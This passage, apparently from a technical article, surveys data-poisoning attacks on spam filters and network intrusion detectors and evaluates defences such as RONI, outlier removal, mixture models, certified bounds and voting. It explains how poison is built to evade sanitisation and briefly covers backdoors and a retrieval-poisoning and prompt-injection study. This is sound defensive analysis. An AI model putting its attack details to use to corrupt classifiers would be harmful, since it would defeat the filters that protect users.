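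Being cautious about replacing a model can also reduce accuracy. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues replayed 13 streams of traffic in their original order, and always replacing the model never did worse overall than keeping the old one. In one replay, a model trained on Wednesday's traffic had a balanced accuracy of 52% on Friday's, barely better than chance. Always replacing it added 35 points and the strict check added 29, but the most cautious statistical rule added less than 1.

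These results come from public datasets and a detector too inaccurate to deploy as it stands. Under drift, it raised false alarms on 27% to 31% of benign flows in two of the three datasets. More importantly, the researchers assume that nobody tampers with the training data, the alarms or the labelled flows used in the check, and they don't claim that the check defends against poisoning.

A check on labelled flows might catch a crude attack that makes the new model obviously worse, but a narrow attack would often pass. Suppose poisoning makes the new model miss 5% of the intrusions that the old one caught. If the check includes 16 of those intrusions, the chance that none is affected is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. A backdoor would almost certainly pass, because the labelled flows are unlikely to contain its trigger. The operators also need enough intrusions to test on. When intrusions made up 1% of the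 traffic, about two-thirds of random 32-flow samples contained none.

### Choosing how to retrain

An owner can change when to retrain the system, which data to use and where to get the labels. An attacker can exploit each of these choices.

| Choice | What it gives the defender | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain often | A quick response to new disguises | More rounds in which to shift the classifier, and faster feedback |
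| Retrain rarely | More time to inspect the data | A fixed target to probe, and longer use of each disguise |
| Retrain after a drift alarm | Less work in quiet periods | Influence over the timing |
| Use a short window of recent data | Quick adaptation, and poison that soon drops out | A larger share of the training set for the same number of messages |
| Use a long window | Dilution of any one burst of poison | Poison that lasts longer once it is in |
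| Let the classifier label new data | No labelling costs | A benign label for every item that evades detection |
| Have people review the labels | Fewer false labels | A chance to waste the reviewers' time |

The training window that best suits an attacker depends on the attack. If a filter sees 1,000 messages a week and an attacker sends 50 of them in a single week, those 50 make up 5% of a one-week window and disappear at the next retraining. In a 20-week window they make up only 0.25%, but they stay for 20 weeks. A company that wants to block a rival's bid on a known date would prefer its victim to use the short window. The long window is better for an attacker who plants a backdoor and may not use it for months.

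Self-labelling looks like the worst choice for security, because a mistake in one round becomes a training label in the next. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite work by Kan and colleagues in which a self-updating malware detector got worse as it retrained on its own unchecked labels. Self-labelling is tempting because labelling by hand is expensive.

Human review works best against false labels, such as dishonest "not spam" votes. It helps much less against a dictionary attack, because the attack's messages are correctly labeled as spam. Reviewers would need to decide separately whether the filter should train on them.

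## Which defences work, and where do they fail?

A correctly labelled message can still be unsafe to train on. Nelson and colleagues, who described the dictionary attack, also proposed a test for such messages called *reject on negative impact* (RONI). It trains one filter with the message and one without, then compares their errors on mail whose labels the owner trusts. Other defences look for examples unlike the rest, limit how much any example can change the classifier, or restrict who can supply data.

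### Testing the effect of each message

In the 2008 test, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from a pool of mail. They trained SpamBayes on the 20 training messages, with and without the candidate message, and counted the change in errors on the 50 validation messages. They averaged the results over five random samples. One extra message has a large effect on a training set of 20, so the damage is easy to measure.

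Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two catches all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. However, the experiment was small, and some ordinary spam also did a lot of damage relative to the number of ham messages, which made up only about 25 of the 50 validation messages.

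Barreno and colleagues refined the method in 2010. They used three pairs of training and validation sets, with 100 messages in each set, and chose the cut-off using 50 other messages already in the inbox. RONI rejected a candidate message if the resulting change in accuracy on ham or spam was more than three standard deviations below the median change for those 50.

The refined version of RONI again rejected every dictionary attack message. With 1% contamination, the attack that included every possible word had cut the share of ham reaching the inbox to 4.6%, and RONI restored it to 95%. RONI also wrongly excluded 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam from training. With no attack, it reduced the share of ham accepted from 97% to 95% but increased the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggested that training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate.

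RONI did much worse against focused attacks than against dictionary attacks. It rejected 7% of the focused attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the words in the target email, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Only 21% of the target emails reached the inbox when the attacker knew every word. A dictionary attack raises the spam scores of words in all kinds of mail, so the damage shows up in the validation messages. A focused attack is aimed at one future email, which may have little in common with those messages.

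RONI tests messages one at a time, so a dictionary attacker could also try to evade it by splitting the dictionary among many messages, each of which does less damage alone. It is unclear how many of these messages RONI would catch, because the published tests don't report on them separately.

Testing every message also increased training time about a hundredfold in the 2010 experiments, though these made no attempt at efficiency. RONI can slow down learning too, because a new kind of spam may resemble ham in the validation set. If that set contains real invoices, for example, RONI might reject the first fake ones from training. The test measures how much a message harms the classification of past mail, so it depends on the stationarity assumption it is supposed to protect.

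### Removing examples that look out of place

Outlier removal takes less computation. It is a form of *data sanitisation*, in which the owner removes suspect examples before training. A simple version calculates the average of each category and discards the examples furthest from it. Another discards examples that lie far from their nearest neighbours. Poisoned examples often have to differ from legitimate ones to do damage, so these rules can work well against an attacker who doesn't try to evade them.

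False labels can also make an example stand out. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) proposes a defence against Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines. The method groups examples by their features alone, then adds the label as an extra feature and measures each example's distance from others in its group. A 7 labelled as 1 may look ordinary among other 7s until the comparison includes its label. Laishram and Phoha report that the method removes most of the poisoned examples, but they tested it on handwritten digits, with an attack that was not designed to evade it.

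For email, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, took a different approach. A naive Bayes filter learns a single set of word frequencies for spam, so poison mixed in with real spam distorts all of it. Their defence allows for two kinds of spam-labelled mail:

1. It starts with one set of word frequencies typical of known spam and another closer to ham.
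2. It calculates how likely each spam-labelled message is to belong to each set.
3. It recalculates both sets, weighting each message by those probabilities.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle.
5. It discards the set whose messages mostly look like ham, and uses the other as its model of spam.

A statistical test decides whether two sets fit the data enough better than one to justify the extra complexity.

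Miller and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 messages from the TREC 2005 corpus. The attack messages were of normal length, and their word frequencies followed those of ham. When the filter retrained on new mail containing the attack, its accuracy stayed around 90% at every attack size tested, up to 100,000 messages. The ordinary filter's accuracy fell sharply after about 20,000, by which point the attacker had written more than half of the training set. That is far more contamination than the 1% that crippled SpamBayes, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence handles small attacks.

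One advantage of the mixture method over RONI is that it can work without a clean training set. Miller and colleagues point out that RONI assumes the owner has such a set and only needs to check additions to it. If the set contained attack data from the start, the owner would have to guess which of a vast number of subsets is clean. In that situation, the mixture method still worked well against heavy attacks but did no better than the ordinary filter against light ones.

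The defence assumes that spam-labelled mail resembling ham is poison. Fraudsters make fake invoices resemble ham, so the filter might discard them as poison and never learn to block them. Miller and colleagues also leave open how to handle real changes in spam during an attack, or an attacker who poisons ham and spam together.

### Poison built to pass inspection

An attacker who expects outlier removal can design an attack to evade it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks designed to pass five kinds of filter at once. Two measured distance from the average of each category. The other three measured distance from nearest neighbours, distance from a PCA-style subspace, and loss under a model trained on all the data.

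An attacker can fool some of these filters by sending several similar messages. If six messages are nearly identical, each has five close neighbours, even if the group looks very different from everyone else's mail. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-category support vector machine and filters of a suitable shape, an attacker can get the full effect of any attack with copies of two points, one in each category. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

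The filters based on category averages are harder to fool this way, because they remove extreme points and a small amount of the remaining poison barely moves an average. The attacker looks for the most damaging points within the filters' limits. Two of the three attacks also start from a *decoy*, a classifier that fits the training data fairly well but does badly on the test data. The attacker then looks for points that pass the filters and pull the trained classifier towards the decoy. These points have a low loss under the poisoned classifier, so discarding high-loss examples may not remove them.

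Koh and colleagues tested the attacks on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection. The attacker added about 124 poisoned examples, 3% of the original number. The defender removed 5% of each category, more examples than the attacker had added, but the strongest attack still raised the error rate from 3% to about 24% against the most effective defence. Each older attack failed against at least one defence. The fastest new attack took 27 seconds to find poisoned examples that raised the error rate to 17%.

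This attacker knows the clean training set, the test set and the training method, and chooses both the labels and the features of the poisoned examples. Those examples are possible word counts, but they may not correspond to any readable email. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the filter that discards high-loss examples greatly reduced the damage. Keeping those details secret therefore helps somewhat, but the defender shouldn't rely on it.

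Milder poison can also get past defences. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), a review, describes research in which outlier detection struggled with flipped labels because the poisoned points closely resembled real data. But when Koh and colleagues tried label flipping against their filters, it did much less damage than poison with carefully chosen features.

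A stricter filter would catch more poison but also throw away more honest data. *SAGE* (2026) describes this over-filtering as common among methods that assume little about which data are trustworthy. It cites image tests in which none of five criteria for picking clean examples was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

### Limiting what an example can do

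The owner can use a learning method that poison affects less, instead of trying to find the poison. *Robust statistics* offers two measures of how well a method resists contamination. The *breakdown point* is the share of the data an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. The *influence function* describes how much a small amount of contamination changes the result, depending on where the attacker puts it.

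The numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, the mean rises to 209.2 and the median stays at 12. An attacker who controls one of the five numbers can move the mean any distance, but needs to control three to do the same to the median. The share of the data an attacker must control to do this is called the breakdown point. For large samples, it is practically zero for the mean and 50% for the median.

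An attacker could also leave the five numbers unchanged and add a sixth. Adding 15 raises both the mean and the median to 12.5. Adding 1,000 raises the mean to about 177, but the median is still 12.5. In terms of the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, if Q puts all its probability on one value z, the mean moves by α(z − mean). The mean's influence function is therefore z − mean, which grows without limit as z moves away from the mean. The median's influence function is bounded because it depends only on whether z is above or below the median.

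Barreno and colleagues recommend learning methods with a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function. ANTIDOTE, a PCA detector rebuilt around a median-based measure, shows that such methods can work on real network traffic. However, a high breakdown point only rules out unlimited damage. If an attacker replaces the 10 and the 11 in the set 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 with 1,000s, the median rises from 12 to 14, the highest honest value. Even a small shift can be enough to let an attack through, as Kloft and Laskov found with web exploits.

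Another problem, Koh and colleagues note, is that the error of many traditional robust methods grows with the square root of the number of features. The Enron emails had 5,116 features, whose square root is about 72. Newer algorithms avoid this growth, but some do so only under strong assumptions about the data.

Regularisation, the penalty for complexity, also limits the effect of any one example, but increasing it can make poisoning more damaging. In Koh and colleagues' tests, stronger regularisation generally raised the error rate when the defender filtered by distance from the category average. The poison and the points the filter removed were the same, so the change came from the classifier. A heavily regularised classifier is less able to fit both the honest data and a few poisoned points, so it fits the honest data worse. However, stronger regularisation sometimes helped the high-loss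 filter catch more poison.

### Guarantees against every attack

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a better one. A *certified defence* calculates a limit on the damage that any attack of a given size could do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang developed one in 2017 that combines training with outlier removal.

The basic argument is short. Let r be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, which equals α/(1 − α). Let g be any classifier the owner could have chosen, and f the one that training produces. Leaving regularisation aside, training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so f's total can't exceed g's. Losses are never negative, so f's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed g's total either. This gives

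average clean loss of f ≤ average clean loss of g + r × highest loss of g on any point the filter accepts

Suppose g has an average hinge loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 4 on any point that passes the outlier filter. If r is 0.03, the trained classifier's clean loss is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 4, or 0.17. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 17% of the clean training data can be misclassified, whatever poison the attacker chose. Without the filter, the attacker could send a point on which g has a loss of 4,000, and the limit would be useless.

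The guarantee assumes that the poison doesn't change what the filter accepts, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples. To apply it to future mail, the owner must also assume that there are enough clean training data and that future mail comes from the same distribution. The guarantee covers average loss, so it doesn't ensure that any particular email will arrive.

According to Koh and colleagues, the 2017 method certified two image datasets against small amounts of poisoned data but couldn't certify the Enron emails or a set of film reviews. They suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more features and its categories are harder to separate. Their own attacks confirmed that the missing guarantee for Enron reflected a real weakness.

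Voting offers another kind of guarantee. The owner divides the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains a classifier on each, and takes the majority's answer. Each added example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If five classifiers all agree, reversing the result takes at least three added examples. The guarantee applies to each classified item separately, including one the attacker targets. But protection against 100 added examples would take at least 201 classifiers, each trained on about 0.5% of the data.

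### Changing the thresholds

Some defences are meant to limit the effect of poisoned training data on a filter's decisions, even though the data still change the filter. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam. If spam still scored higher than ham, the owner could restore the filter by raising the thresholds.

Nelson and colleagues tested this with *dynamic thresholds*. They trained SpamBayes on half of the training set, scored the other half, and chose new thresholds to separate the ham and spam in it. During dictionary attacks, the filter never sent ham to the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount "unsure". But with 1% contamination, it marked almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

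The attack probably changes how messages rank as well as how high they score. The scores of rare words change most, so a legitimate message full of unusual names may score higher than ordinary spam, in which case no threshold can separate the two.

### Combining several classifiers

Another way to limit the damage is to run several classifiers, called experts, and give more weight to those that have made fewer mistakes. *Regret* is the combination's total loss minus the total loss of the expert that turns out to be best. If the best of three filters makes 60 mistakes on 1,000 messages and the combination makes 80, the regret is 20.

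A standard method of adjusting the weights keeps the expected regret, the number of extra mistakes compared with the best single expert, below √((K/2) × ln M) for K messages and M experts. For three experts, this limit is about 23 extra mistakes in 1,000 messages and about 234 in 100,000, or 0.23%. The limit holds even if an attacker chooses every message. Barreno and colleagues saw combining experts as a way to force attackers to defeat a whole set of classifiers with different strengths. The owner can also add an expert designed to resist a new attack.

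The guarantee limits only how much worse the combination does than the best expert. If all the experts train on the same poisoned mail, even the best may be bad, and the combination will perform about as badly. Including one expert that never retrains would help, because nobody can poison it, although it would gradually become outdated. The method also needs the correct label after each prediction to update the weights. A rival who wants the filter to block one bid adds at most one mistake, which the guarantee easily allows.

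### Controlling who supplies the data

Records of where data came from can help the owner decide what to admit to the training set. Mail from addresses known for spam needs particular care. Miller and colleagues describe an attacker who sends mail from such addresses because the filter will automatically train on it as spam. The owner can prevent this by blocking mail from those addresses without training on it, but then loses some easily labelled examples of real spam.

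The time when an example arrived can also help show whether it is part of an attack. Koh and colleagues describe 2008 work by Cretu and colleagues, which assumes that an attack will affect only short periods in a long training set. This assumption fits a sudden burst of spam much better than a boiling frog attack, in which the attacker adds a little chaff every week.

Limits on each sender or account force an attacker to use many accounts, but accounts are cheap. If each account could send only one message, then at the price in the Hotmail complaint, $15 per thousand accounts, a dictionary attack of 101 messages would cost about $1.50. The 5 million messages that Kaspersky's ordinary attack needed would cost $75,000. Such a limit is therefore more effective against attacks that need a large volume of mail. Giving new accounts little or no weight would raise the cost further, but it would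 also reduce the influence of honest new users.

Several of these defences rely on trusted data, which the owner also has to protect. Some detectors store old examples in a *replay buffer* and mix them into each update so that the model doesn't forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that the system treats this buffer as trusted data at every future update, so one corrupted example can keep doing harm.

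A trusted test set would have exposed the ordinary attack in Kaspersky's experiment if it had contained the rival company's real mail with correct labels. But such a set covers only the cases that someone thought to include, as does the check before a new model replaces the old one. Koh and colleagues asked why an owner with plenty of trusted data would train on anything else. They said it was an open question whether a small trusted set can defeat attackers without rejecting unusual but legitimate data.

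### Do recent tests use attackers who know the defence?

A defence that stops attackers who don't know about it may fail against attackers who do. Recent studies differ in which kind of attacker they test, and several leave out informed ones.

Spelter and colleagues looked for backdoors in a network intrusion detector by comparing it with a model trained on a small, trusted dataset. They changed one feature at a time and ranked the features by how differently the two models reacted. In the two examples they show in full, the poisoned feature ranked first in one and second in the other. Once they had found the trigger, they could disable the neurons that responded to it. Their attacker didn't try to avoid this search. An attacker who did might spread the trigger over several features, which Spelter and colleagues acknowledge can weaken the signal from each.

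*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) studies a detector that looks up similar cases in a store of 2,000 documents before it classifies traffic. The defence ranks suspicious documents lower in the results. It did no measurable harm on clean traffic, but the detector was already weak, scoring 0.27 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms across ten categories. The researchers set the defence's thresholds using clean documents before the attack. They left out attackers who place poison close to normal examples, although these attackers are the most likely to defeat the defence.

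Two other studies found that existing defences failed even when the attacker hadn't adapted to them. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), the tests that used one source of antivirus labels showed an attack on undefended malware detectors succeeding 92% of the time on average. The researchers applied several defences to the same poisoned data, including a vote among five classifiers trained on separate parts of it. None stopped the attack consistently, and most combinations of detector and defence left its success rate close to the original. The poisoned files were working programs that resembled normal ones. A five-way vote guarantees protection against at most two added examples, so its failure here isn't surprising.

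*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) concerns models that predict a number instead of a category. Its attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and limits how unusual the poisoned data look. This attack got past defences of several designs. Neither study used spam or network traffic, but both suggest that an attacker doesn't need the detailed knowledge that Koh and colleagues assumed.

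For spam filters, the clearest successes are still RONI against dictionary attacks in 2008 and 2010 and the mixture model in 2018. None of the attackers in those tests adapted to the defence. The table compares the main defences on the available evidence. Where no test exists, the entries are inferred from how the defence works.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
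| RONI | Dictionary attacks | Most focused attacks, and probably backdoors | About 100 times the training time, plus trusted mail |
| Outlier removal | Poison that looks unusual | Clustered poison, and poison designed to stay within the limits | Loss of honest data |
| Mixture model | Large amounts of ham-like mail labelled as spam | Light attacks present from the start, and attacks on both labels | Real spam that resembles ham may be discarded |
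| Robust statistics | Extreme values, such as bursts of chaff | Small shifts, and attackers with more than half the data | New thresholds, and larger errors with many features |
| Certified outlier removal | Any broad attack up to a stated size, on some image data | Targeted attacks, and broad attacks on the Enron emails | Strong assumptions about the data |
| Voting among separate classifiers | A few added examples | Larger attacks | Less training data for each classifier |
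| Dynamic thresholds | Ham going to the spam folder | The loss of order between ham and spam | Almost all spam marked "unsure" |
| Combined experts | Attacks that leave at least one expert accurate | Poison that affects every expert, and single targets | Several classifiers and prompt, correct labels |
| Disabling neurons | Most of the backdoors tested in a flow detector | Part of one backdoor, and perhaps triggers spread over many features | Trusted data and a search for the trigger |
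| Limits on senders and accounts | Large attacks from a few sources | Attackers with many accounts | Less influence for honest new users |
| Trusted test set | Broad losses of accuracy | Backdoors, and targets nobody thought to include | Labelling, and keeping the set secure |
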